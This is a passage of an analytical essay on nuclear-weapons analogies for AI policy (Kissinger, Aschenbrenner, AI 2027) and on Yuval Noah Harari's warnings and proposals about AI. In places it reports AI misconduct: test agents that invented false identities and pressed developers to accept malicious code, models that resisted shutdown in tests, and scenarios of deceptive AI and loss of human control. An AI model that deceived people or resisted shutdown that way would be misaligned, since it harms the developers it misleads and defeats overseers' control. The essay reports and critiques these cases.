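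The talks with China followed Kissinger's advice more closely. In July 2023, aged 100, he flew to Beijing and met Xi. In October, he and Allison published an article suggesting that Biden and Xi meet around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco the next month. The two presidents did meet, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

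Even so, this is evidence of good timing more than of influence. Diplomats had been preparing the San Francisco meeting for months, and Britain had already invited China to a summit on AI safety. The trip to Beijing proves that Kissinger had access to Xi, which hardly any other writer on AI could claim, but it doesn't prove that he persuaded him. No known memo or named official connects the article to the presidents' agenda.

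### Richard Rhodes and his readers

The people building AI mostly learned their nuclear history from one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). It won a Pulitzer Prize and, in about 900 pages, follows the physics from the first studies of the atom to Hiroshima. In a 2023 interview, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, Patel told Rhodes that the book had become a cult classic among AI researchers, which Rhodes hadn't known.

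Patel explained why the comparison appeals to AI researchers. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, years before most of his colleagues took the idea seriously. AI researchers believe they have seen something similar in "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as they grow. They extend the curve until it reaches something like human intelligence, and feel that they must be at about page 400 of Rhodes's history of the bomb.

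Cory Weinberg visited Rhodes for The Information in the summer of 2026 and found that Anthropic's employee book club had ordered 100 copies of Rhodes's book and invited him to speak. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that he identifies with Szilard. That is an uncomfortable choice, because Szilard drafted the letter from Einstein that first interested President Roosevelt in the bomb but lost his influence when the army took over, and his petition against using the bomb on Japan never reached President Truman.

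Other readers prefer other parts of the story. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, by someone who works on AI governance, recommends the last few chapters, where scientists and officials begin to understand how the weapon will change world politics. *Notes on Dark Sun* instead recommends Rhodes's later book on the hydrogen bomb, whose period looks more like AI in the 2020s than the Manhattan Project does. By then the United States was scaling up a technology it already had, its rival was a communist power, spies were stealing secrets from the laboratories, and a shortage of computing was delaying the work.

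Rhodes's own views do not clearly support any of them. In 2023 he told Patel that AI would be at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and that people "have no idea what's coming". When he spoke to Anthropic's staff in late 2025, he stressed that people had feared new technologies before. He told Weinberg that preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal the "devil's excrement", that people protested against cars, and that each time society slowly brought the new thing under control through laws and customs.

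The bomb fits that view poorly, because the alarm about it was justified. Gradual control also works best when early mistakes are survivable and there is time to learn from them. Kissinger and Allison doubted that there would be enough time even for ordinary treaty negotiations over AI.

The Manhattan Project also rested on a false premise, which its admirers seldom mention. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the Allies feared that Hitler had a head start, and as Rhodes told Patel, they had no reliable way to check. But the German programme never came close to a bomb. When this became clear, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project. Rhodes thinks some country would eventually have built the bomb even without the war, though perhaps more slowly.

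### The call for a new Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to see AI the way Szilard had seen fission. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his own account because he had asked outsiders for comments on a safety document. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

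Its fourth part, *IV. The Project*, argues that no start-up can handle superintelligence. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," Aschenbrenner wrote. He expected officials to ignore the danger, as they had in the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, and then to act suddenly after a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that helped an amateur make a biological weapon. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and by 2027 or 2028 a few hundred researchers would be working at a secure site. He did not expect outright nationalisation, and thought the companies might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

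Aschenbrenner favored a government project because he thought companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and because he thought a private chief executive should not command the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argued that competition may push companies to rush when they ought to slow down, whereas a government with a secure lead could spend part of it on safety. He described his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he also made a recommendation when he wrote that an earlier start seems better if a government project is inevitable.

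Aschenbrenner also drew on the diplomatic history of the bomb. For America's allies, he proposed something like the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the bomb. He would offer other countries a deal modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and give up building their own. Unlike Kissinger and Allison, he wanted the United States to win the race first and then set the terms.

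*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that the 2027 date depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has since advanced fast enough to weaken that objection. Aschenbrenner's political forecast has been less accurate so far, because the leading American companies have not merged and still compete fiercely.

People in Washington read the essay. Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka shared it online in September 2024, while he was running for president. Two months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. This was the first recommendation in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. The Commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to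 give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

There is little evidence that the recommendation came from Aschenbrenner's essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which warns that foreign powers have probably already penetrated the AI companies, cites the essay, Ivanka Trump's post and the Commission's report together, but this shows only that readers connected them. Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission, told Axios for *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had proposed the idea himself, and he did not mention the essay in the published interview. He argued that China might surprise the United States at any time and that it would be unwise to wait for the intelligence agencies to warn of it.

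Kuiken also had a more ordinary view of the Manhattan Project than Aschenbrenner did. He described it and the Apollo moon programme as sets of contracts with industry. When Axios asked about people losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. He was treating AGI as something a government can own, which people who fear losing control of it doubt.

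The Commission also had trouble showing that there was a race. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report's almost 800 pages barely mention AGI outside the recommendation to build it. China had said since 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that could mean selling more software and robots. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The lack of evidence in the report doesn't prove that China was not racing, but it means the Commission asked for a wartime effort with about as little evidence as the scientists of 1939, who at least knew about the physics research in Berlin.

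A year later, President Trump used the comparison for something much milder. His order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It told the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a research platform. The department had to name at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and try to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The Department of Energy's announcement (2025) set a target of doubling the productivity of American research.

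The order launching the Genesis Mission does not mention AGI or any plan to merge companies, and its spending depends on money that Congress has yet to approve. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission's scale to Apollo. By then, "Manhattan Project" had come to mean little more than a large and urgent government programme.

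### *AI 2027* and the vice-president

Another way to influence officials is to write a fictional history of the future. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, covers the next few years. An imaginary American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company then finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. In one of the two endings, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, but a very small group of them ends up with enormous power.

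Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI in 2024, and they expected much the same sequence of breakthroughs, espionage and government involvement. Aschenbrenner saw this as a contest that the United States must win, whereas in Kokotajlo's story that belief leads to disaster. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about the forecast.

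Six days later the *New York Times* released Douthat's interview with the Vice-President, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

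This is unusually good evidence that a text reached someone in power. Zvi discussed it in *AI #117*, a newsletter on AI, under the heading "Write That Essay", and told readers they would be surprised who might read theirs. It is less clear whether the scenario changed Vance's mind. He treated a pause as an open question, which many politicians would not have done in 2025, but the reason he gave for doubting it was the same reasoning that leads to the worse of the scenario's two endings.

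### A race or a treaty

Both camps have to leave out part of the nuclear story. The United States won the first race but kept its monopoly for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen designs. A second Manhattan Project might not secure a longer lead. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive, which Bostrom had also thought possible. If so, the bomb is a poor guide to what happens after the race, because the United States never turned its monopoly into lasting control of the world.

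The history of nuclear arms control also poses a problem for supporters of an AI treaty. The plan for international control failed in 1946, and the main limits on weapons came after both sides had built enormous arsenals and been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. This suggests that rivals negotiate once they have frightened each other, which would be too late if no one could recover from the first serious accident with superintelligence. Many of the agreements have since collapsed. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* lists the American withdrawal from one missile treaty in 2019 and Russia's suspension of another, New START, in 2023. It still presents the way hostile powers once agreed to reduce shared risks as a practical lesson.

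American politicians were still divided along these lines in spring 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, who cites nuclear treaties as a precedent, brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. AI safety was nevertheless on the agenda for Trump's coming summit with Xi. The NonZero Newsletter had earlier used another Cold War document, George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, to measure how far American policy towards China would have to change because of AI.

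### How far the comparison holds

The release of the film *Oppenheimer* in July 2023 set off the widest public argument about comparing AI to the atomic bomb. As Marketplace noted in *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), leaders of AI companies had already been comparing their technology's risks with those of nuclear weapons. In *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, the computer scientist Theodore Kim and the nuclear physicist Shelly Lesher rejected the comparison, arguing that duty drove the atomic scientists whereas greed drives AI. This contrast is too simple, because several founders of AI companies began with fears much like Szilard's. An AI researcher complained in Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* that the pressure on laboratories to see themselves as a new Manhattan Project was confusing an already tense field, and that some of the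 parallels were technically wrong.

Scholars of the period have tended to correct the analogy rather than reject it. In an Atlantic essay, the political scientist John Mark Hansen focused on the Chicago laboratory instead of Los Alamos. The Chicago scientists had finished most of their work by 1945 and had time to think about its consequences. Hansen drew on the historian Alice Kimball Smith, who described how they argued for showing Japan the bomb's power before using it, reducing secrecy and avoiding an arms race. They lost the argument about Japan but helped persuade Congress in 1946 to put atomic energy under civilian control. Hansen concluded that people cannot undo a discovery but can regulate its effects.

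The analogy is weakest on ownership. Companies such as DuPont ran plants for the Manhattan Project, so Kuiken was right that it relied on contracts, but the government owned the bomb and was its only customer. AI companies sell their models to the public and pay for much of their own research. A president could have cancelled the Manhattan Project by cutting off its money, but would need new laws, or a very broad reading of old ones, to stop private AI development. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Torenberg (2026) recalls the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* where Truman tells Oppenheimer that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. The people who built the bomb and those who decided to use it were clearly different in 1945, but an AI company may both build a system and decide how to use it.

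The analogy works better for materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large factories that few countries can build. The most advanced AI needs specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The Biden administration restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022. It spoke publicly of American competitiveness, but The Japan Times (2023) described arms control as a second aim at the Pentagon and the National Security Council. Without the chips, the Chinese military might develop AI weapons more slowly, which would leave time to agree on rules.

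But chips have many harmless uses, and programmers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. A trained model is also much easier to steal than a bomb. A spy who copies one needs only enough computers to run it, while a spy who copied the design of a bomb still had to find the uranium.

AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, and seismographs can pick up an underground test. Kissinger and Allison call the essence of AI "conceptual" and therefore hard to verify. This is probably an exaggeration, since the data centres that train the largest models are enormous buildings that use conspicuous amounts of electricity. But nobody can see from outside whether the computers are designing a weapon or answering students' questions. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concluded that a ban on every military use of AI was probably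 not feasible, because the technology is so widely available and has many civilian uses. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reached a similar view of the obstacles but set out steps that governments could take early to give later agreements a better chance.

Restraint was also simpler with the bomb, because it meant not using it. Nuclear weapons are useful to their owners even in their silos, and Kissinger and Allison take great comfort from the 78 years in which no country had used one in war. No government will ask for 78 years without AI, because the technology has no value until somebody uses it, so any limits would have to separate dangerous uses from the millions of ordinary ones.

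The largest difference between the bomb and AI is that a bomb has no aims. Deterrence works because leaders know that an attack would bring their own destruction, and only while those leaders control the weapons. The same threat would not obviously restrain an AI system that acts for itself. Kissinger and Allison saw this problem and warned that governments must agree on restraints before machines begin to set their own objectives, but they did not explain what a treaty between the United States and China could do once machines were doing so.

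The nearest thing to a loss of control at Los Alamos was the worry that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that it would not, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation for a superintelligence. The Hoover Institution essay that called Amodei a prophet argues that AI's fate will depend on the uses people design for it. That would be entirely true of a bomb, but Yuval Noah Harari, who often contrasts AI with bombs that cannot decide anything, thinks it may already be false of AI.

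## Yuval Noah Harari's warnings

Harari was a military historian before he wrote about AI. Born in Israel in 1976, he wrote his Oxford doctorate on the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers and later a book on kidnapping, assassination and sabotage in the Middle Ages. Richard Utz, who teaches medievalism studies at Georgia Tech, traces his change of direction to teaching an introductory world history course at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that his colleagues thought beneath them. Having to explain the whole human past in one semester made Harari look for patterns that hold across periods. His lecture notes became *Sapiens*, which came out in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. His books have now sold about 50 million copies in 65 languages.

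*Sapiens* attributes human dominance to language, and especially to the ability of strangers to believe the same fictions. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Harari already had a theory that power belongs to whoever tells the stories. He is not an engineer, and a team of four researchers helps him learn about subjects like AI. In February 2024 Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced at one of his lectures that he was joining it as a fellow (transcript in HackMD's *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*).

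### Why stories would give AI power

Harari argues that millions of strangers can cooperate only if they all accept the same story, whereas a few dozen people can cooperate because they know one another. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with the magazine Noema, he uses the atomic bomb as an example. A brilliant physicist cannot build one alone, because she needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers to enrich it and farmers to feed everyone. All these people work on the same project because they share a religion or ideology, and the experts in that ideology usually give the physicists their orders.

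Harari counts money, law and human rights among the stories people have made up. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which *The Economist* first published in April 2023, he points out that more than 90 per cent of money is only information on computers. It has value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them about it. Until recently only people could make up such stories, and the printing press and radio only spread them. AI can write new stories, laws and scriptures, so Harari concludes that it can affect everything people have built out of language.

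This argument does not require AI to control robots or be conscious. In 2022 Google dismissed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong, which he finds more worrying, because it means a program without feelings led a man to risk a well-paid job for its sake. A month before the *Economist* essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) had argued in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* that AI could get people to shoot someone by telling them the right story.

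Harari put the argument more bluntly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AI would take over anything made of words, so if laws are made of words, it would take over the legal system. This argument is too quick, because AI would need authority as well as skill. A law student may draft a better statute than most legislators could, but it becomes law only if the legislators vote for it. Harari does not explain in the speech why people would hand authority over to AI.

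That August, Harari described how people could hand control of finance to AI in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*. Part of the interview appears in Russian in ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). Harari said that few people understand the bond market because it involves huge amounts of data and difficult mathematics. AI handles both easily, so he predicted that people will let it make more of the decisions and that it will invent financial instruments more complicated than any bond. People will then be like cows, whose lives depend on cheques and shares that they cannot understand. In a crash, officials would follow the AI's advice without knowing the reason for it. In this scenario, people lose control without anyone seizing power, because they delegate one decision after another to a machine that makes each of them better.

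Minton Beddoes asked whether people would simply stop trusting such a system, as many did in 2008. Harari replied that trust would move from people to machines, and that this had already begun. He gave the example of people who distrust journalists but rely on an algorithm to choose their news. His other example was cryptocurrency, which he described as essentially money created by AI. This is wrong about Bitcoin, which follows fixed rules and makes no decisions, so it is a tool by Harari's own definition.

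### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Harari worried mainly about public debate. He asked readers to imagine the 2024 American election with machines mass-producing fake news and political messages, and he, Harris and Raskin suggested in an essay that by 2028 humans might no longer be running the presidential race. AI propaganda did not visibly decide the 2024 election. In 2023 he wanted to control the release of AI products more than the research behind them. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reported that he told a London audience that nobody can stop technology from developing, but that people are not obliged to deploy what they develop. He thought people might have "five, 10, 30" years left in control.

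*Nexus*, published in September 2024, focuses more on the decisions AI makes than on what it writes. The book describes churches, empires and states as information networks. Harari attacks what he calls the naive view, common in Silicon Valley, that more information leads to more truth. Finding the truth takes years of expensive work, and the truth is often unpleasant to hear, whereas anyone can invent a pleasing fiction in minutes. Societies therefore need courts, universities and newspapers that can find and correct mistakes. Dictatorships lack these, and the Soviet economy failed partly because a few people in Moscow could not process all the information sent to them.

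AI might make central control efficient, but Harari also warns dictators that relying on it means admitting a subordinate more capable than themselves. He points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while generals, wives and governors overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* adds, "You can’t send an AI to the gulag."

Later in his Davos speech, Harari asked each leader in the audience whether their country would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and sue in court. He said they should have acted ten years earlier if they had wanted to keep bots from behaving as people on social media, and that in another ten years it would be too late to keep AIs from doing so in banks, courts and churches.

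By the summer of 2026, Harari was talking more about companies. In Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview from Lisbon, he explains why people should fear American technology firms more than killer robots. He was also talking about AI companions. He told *The Economist* that AI can become the closest friend of millions of people at once, whereas Hitler and Stalin could only make a whole country listen to a speech on the radio. He argued that whoever controls the AI can then persuade those people to buy products or support politicians.

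Harari's most quoted date, 2028, also comes from the *Economist* interview. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying that by 2028 "we could have crossed some critical thresholds". The summary above ИноСМИ's translation turned this into a claim that humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028. His quoted words are milder and do not specify the thresholds. In cnyes' account of the interview, *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*, the date is part of an appeal to American voters to question candidates about AI before the midterm elections that November.

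Harari's main forecast was that AI would take control within ten years if the race between companies continued. He took the ten-year figure from Elon Musk but denied that the outcome was inevitable, and said that executives who call it inevitable are avoiding responsibility. He also thought Musk contradicted himself by predicting that AI would run the planet in ten years while worrying that immigration would cause a civil war in Britain in twenty. Harari has no forecasting method of his own. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him in London in October 2026 how much time was left, he answered that nobody had any idea (The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026)).

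Harari has been less clear about what would happen to people. In his Cambridge lecture he said that within a few years AI might escape control and "either enslave or annihilate us". Seven months later he told Noema that a robot rebellion was nowhere in sight and that existing AIs were "idiots" outside their narrow fields. The second claim was true of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, but it was already a poor description of ChatGPT.

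### Alien intelligence

Harari often says that AI should stand for "alien intelligence", because "artificial" suggests that its makers control it. He calls it alien because it processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. The phrase is a useful warning against assuming that a system that talks like a person also thinks like one. AlphaGo is a good example, because in 2016 it won with moves that human experts had considered mistakes.

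At Cambridge, Harari also used the image for a political purpose. The journalist Gillian Tett asked what, short of an invasion by Martians, could bring humanity together, and Harari answered that AI really was an alien invasion. The centre's director, Matthew Connelly, liked the idea but objected that some humans seemed to be welcoming the invaders.

Harari's image of AI as an "alien intelligence" hides the people who make it. Language models learn from human writing, and companies decide what to train and when to sell it. The software vendor Electe's newsletter *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* calls the image a ghost story in which nobody in particular is responsible. It argues that if the danger is an alien mind, people will try to contain it, but if the danger comes from commercial incentives, they should change the incentives. A vendor has reasons to want AI seen as a tool,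 but the objection is fair. Harari has partly answered it by saying that these aliens are coming from California, and by later attacking the companies.

### The hacked operating system

Harari compares language to a computer's operating system. In a talk transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI and the Future of Humanity*, he also calls it a master key to institutions "from banks to temples". Better chatbots therefore matter outside publishing and the media. A system that can write an essay can also write a contract, a sermon or an email that tricks someone into revealing a password.

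But a computer obeys any valid command, whereas people argue, lose interest or ask who is speaking. Money also depends on more than belief, since governments demand taxes in it and courts enforce debts. When Econlib, a libertarian economics site, discussed the essay in May 2023, one reader commented that there had never been a shortage of political propaganda, and that attention was scarce, not text. Another replied by describing "wrong number" scams, in which a swindler texts a stranger, seemingly by accident, and spends weeks winning their trust. A chatbot could do this laborious work almost for free. The second reader had the better argument, since a long private conversation is more likely to persuade someone than a flood of posts. Harari's later emphasis on companions fits this argument.

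### AI bureaucrats

Harari says a top tax lawyer would be helpless on the savannah but inside the American legal system is more powerful than all the world's lions. He argues that AI gains power in the same way, by working inside banks, armies and hospitals. It doesn't need an army of robots if it already decides who gets a loan or which building to bomb. In *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, Gardels connects this argument with Hannah Arendt's account of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, who in her view carried out terrible policies without thinking about them.

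This is Harari's most useful image, because it describes systems that already exist and does not depend on superintelligence. It also explains why he doubts that anyone could just switch AI off. Even if a company can shut down one faulty model, a country cannot close all its hospitals and banks on the day it discovers a mistake. His main evidence is social media. Companies designed their algorithms to keep people on the site for longer, and the algorithms promoted outrage because it did this best, although nobody had asked for it.

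The image of AI as a bureaucrat can make it seem that AI has the final say when it only gives advice. Harari was careful about this when Noema asked him about the war in Gaza. Some of the people he had consulted said that Israeli officers bombed whatever the AI selected, with little checking, while others said that human analysts reviewed every target. He did not know which to believe, and thought that practice had probably varied during the war. The image also leaves out that somebody appointed these officials and could limit their powers, though this is harder once an institution depends on them.

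### AI immigrants

In his Davos speech, Harari compared AIs to millions of immigrants who arrive at the speed of light and need no visas. He said that people who oppose immigration fear that immigrants will take jobs, change the culture and be disloyal. He was not sure this was true of all human immigrants, but thought it would certainly be true of AIs. He said the AIs would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China.

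The comparison is most convincing on the question of loyalty. A small country that runs its schools and hospitals on foreign AI depends on a supplier that it cannot vote out and that the American government can pressure. Harari noted that the American government encourages other countries to close their borders to people but open them to American AI.

Harari's comparison of AI to immigrants is otherwise misleading. Immigrants choose to move, have interests of their own and can become citizens, while a foreign chatbot is an imported product. Trade rules, procurement and competition law suit it better than border control. The comparison also relies on hostility to real immigrants for its force, even though Harari distances himself from it. And it does not help his case against legal personhood for AI, because immigrants are people and already have rights.

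### AI as an author of scripture

Harari noted in 2023 that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory had treated anonymous internet posts as a sacred text. People probably wrote those posts, but AI could write similar texts in the future. Most religions have claimed that their holy books came from a non-human intelligence, and he suggested that such a claim might soon be true. At Davos he asked what would happen to Judaism, which gives authority to the words in books, once AI knew those books better than any rabbi.

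This image shows that AI could influence people's deepest beliefs without claiming to be divine. It is weaker as an account of religion, since most believers also belong to a community, keep fasts and festivals, and trust teachers they know. Judaism itself offers a counterexample in a famous Talmudic story, in which a voice from heaven takes one rabbi's side in a dispute about an oven. The other rabbis overrule it because the law is no longer in heaven and they decide by majority. They would presumably not defer to a computer either. Harari allows for this possibility when he says that the place left for humans will depend on how much they value wisdom that cannot be put into words.

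### His proposals and existing law

Harari's most consistent proposal is that AI should not pretend to be human. In 2023 he called for a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI, arguing that people cannot hold a democratic debate if they don't know whether they are talking to a person. He also proposed an equivalent of the American drug regulator to test AI before its release, and a tax on large AI investments to pay for regulation. In 2026 he called for an immediate ban on legal personhood for AI and urged voters to ask politicians how they would stop companies from selling AI companions to children.

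Laws against impersonation already existed when Harari wrote. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had proposed a general rule by 2016. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The European Commission included this duty in its first draft in April 2021, two years before Harari's essay. Utah passed a disclosure law in 2024. New York and California have since required the makers of companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person.

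These rules are narrower than the ban Harari wants. California's 2018 law covers only sales and votes, and the EU's duty falls on companies that regulators can find and fine, so it does little to stop anonymous propagandists abroad. An AI agent may also lie without its owner's knowledge, and a law requiring companies to label their chatbots doesn't solve the problem of making agents honest. 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026) discusses his warning alongside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models invented false identities and tried to persuade software developers to accept malicious code. The agents did this to complete a cybersecurity task.

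Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, all before Harari's Davos speech. Idaho and Utah also excluded animals and parts of nature, so their legislators were probably thinking about environmental lawsuits as much as AI. In 2017, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one.

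Refusing to grant AI legal personhood might achieve less than Harari expects. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law allows someone to set up a limited liability company, put software in charge of it and then withdraw. The company would be a legal person with no human running it, even though no legislature had granted rights to AI.

Harari's argument about moral rights is more contentious. He says there is no evidence that AI feels anything, and that people should resist calls for AI rights now because AI will manipulate the debate. Unlike a cow, an AI companion can campaign for better treatment, and it can use what it has learned from talking to someone for hours a day to gain their sympathy. This is a good reason to distrust what an AI says about its own feelings, but an AI that did have feelings could manipulate people in the same way, so the argument doesn't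 settle whether people owe AI anything. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV also oppose AI rights. Suleyman and Harari discussed the future of intelligence in November 2026 in *On the Eve of Abundance*, in The Humanist Review, which Microsoft publishes.

No known bill, hearing or official memo credits Harari with any of these rules, and most of them came before his proposals. Utz says world leaders regularly consult Harari. That gives him more access than most writers have, but it isn't evidence that he changed a law.

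### The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement

Harari has also signed two of the best-known public appeals about AI, both organised by the Future of Life Institute, the charity that Musk had helped to fund. The letter of March 2023 called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

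Harari's essay with Harris and Raskin appeared in the same month and compared AI to an aeroplane that half of its engineers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The figure came from a survey of more than 700 AI researchers, only a minority of whom had answered that question. The researchers were also guessing, whereas aeroplane engineers can calculate the risk of a crash.

The pause letter had a more visible effect on politics than anything Harari has written alone. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, published a reply. They thought some of the letter was alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked world leaders to hold a summit. Parliament later added rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, but it would probably have done so without the letter because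 ChatGPT had exposed a gap in the draft law. Harari was also only one of thousands of signatories.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is much shorter and more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In a comment released with the statement, Harari wrote that superintelligence would probably break the operating system of human civilisation and that nobody needed it. He recommended building controllable AI tools instead, which suggests that he thinks some AI could be a tool, although he often says that AI is not one.

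The first appeal would have stopped the next generation of models for a few months, including harmless ones, while the second would allow ordinary AI to continue but block superintelligence indefinitely. Harari now holds the second position. When Ressa asked him in October 2026 whether development should stop or pause, he said this was "obviously not what we advocate" and pointed to the benefits of existing AI for medicine and transport. He wanted companies to give up the race to superintelligence, which he called "ideological, almost religious". This leaves open who would decide when a better medical AI had become a superintelligence.

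### Critics of his science and history

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan criticised Harari's science in *Current Affairs* in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. She called him a "science populist", a gifted storyteller who wraps sensational tales around supposed facts, and objected to his treatment of genes and epidemics, among other things. His defenders can reply that his argument about AI depends on how institutions work, which is closer to his own field, and not on genetics.

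But some of his claims about AI are loose in the same way. At Davos he said the past four years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, usually ones researchers designed to provoke this behavior. These results do not show that the models want to live. In the same speech he said that AIs have no mind. He also repeated a story he had heard that day about AIs inventing the name "the watchers" for humans.

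Harari said in London that there was no known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Yet he had told Noema that people who understand physics usually take orders from people who understand ideology. He could answer that the gap between a politician and a physicist is tiny compared with the gap between a chicken and a person, the comparison he used in London. That may be right, but it would mean that we can learn very little about superintelligence from history, and that his authority as a historian counts for less.

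Reviewers of *Nexus* have complained about its history and its tone. The historian Daniel Immerwahr, reviewing the book for *The Atlantic*, questioned whether such an alarming warning helps anyone avoid the danger. Splice Today's *Yuval Noah Harari Cries Wolf in His New Book on AI* disputes Harari's definition of information as whatever connects people, arguing that DNA also contains information. It also describes language models as computers that chop up existing text and glue the pieces together, which is no longer accurate.

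Utz thinks Harari now writes like a medieval chronicler, mixing evidence with moral advice and persuasive anecdotes. He finds signs of this in Harari's 2007 book on medieval special operations, where Harari complained that modern historians are too cautious and asked readers to forgive him if some chronicler had fooled him. Utz argues that university reviewers kept the habit in check while Harari wrote for specialists, and that he now "prophesies freely".

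This criticism applies to one of Harari's examples from Davos. He compared governments adopting AI to Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies, and the mercenaries then took over the country. The story is an effective warning about inviting in a power you cannot control, but it comes from chroniclers, most of whom wrote centuries later, and historians doubt that events happened so neatly. Harari himself warns in *Sapiens* that the better you know a period, the harder it becomes to explain why things happened one way rather than another.

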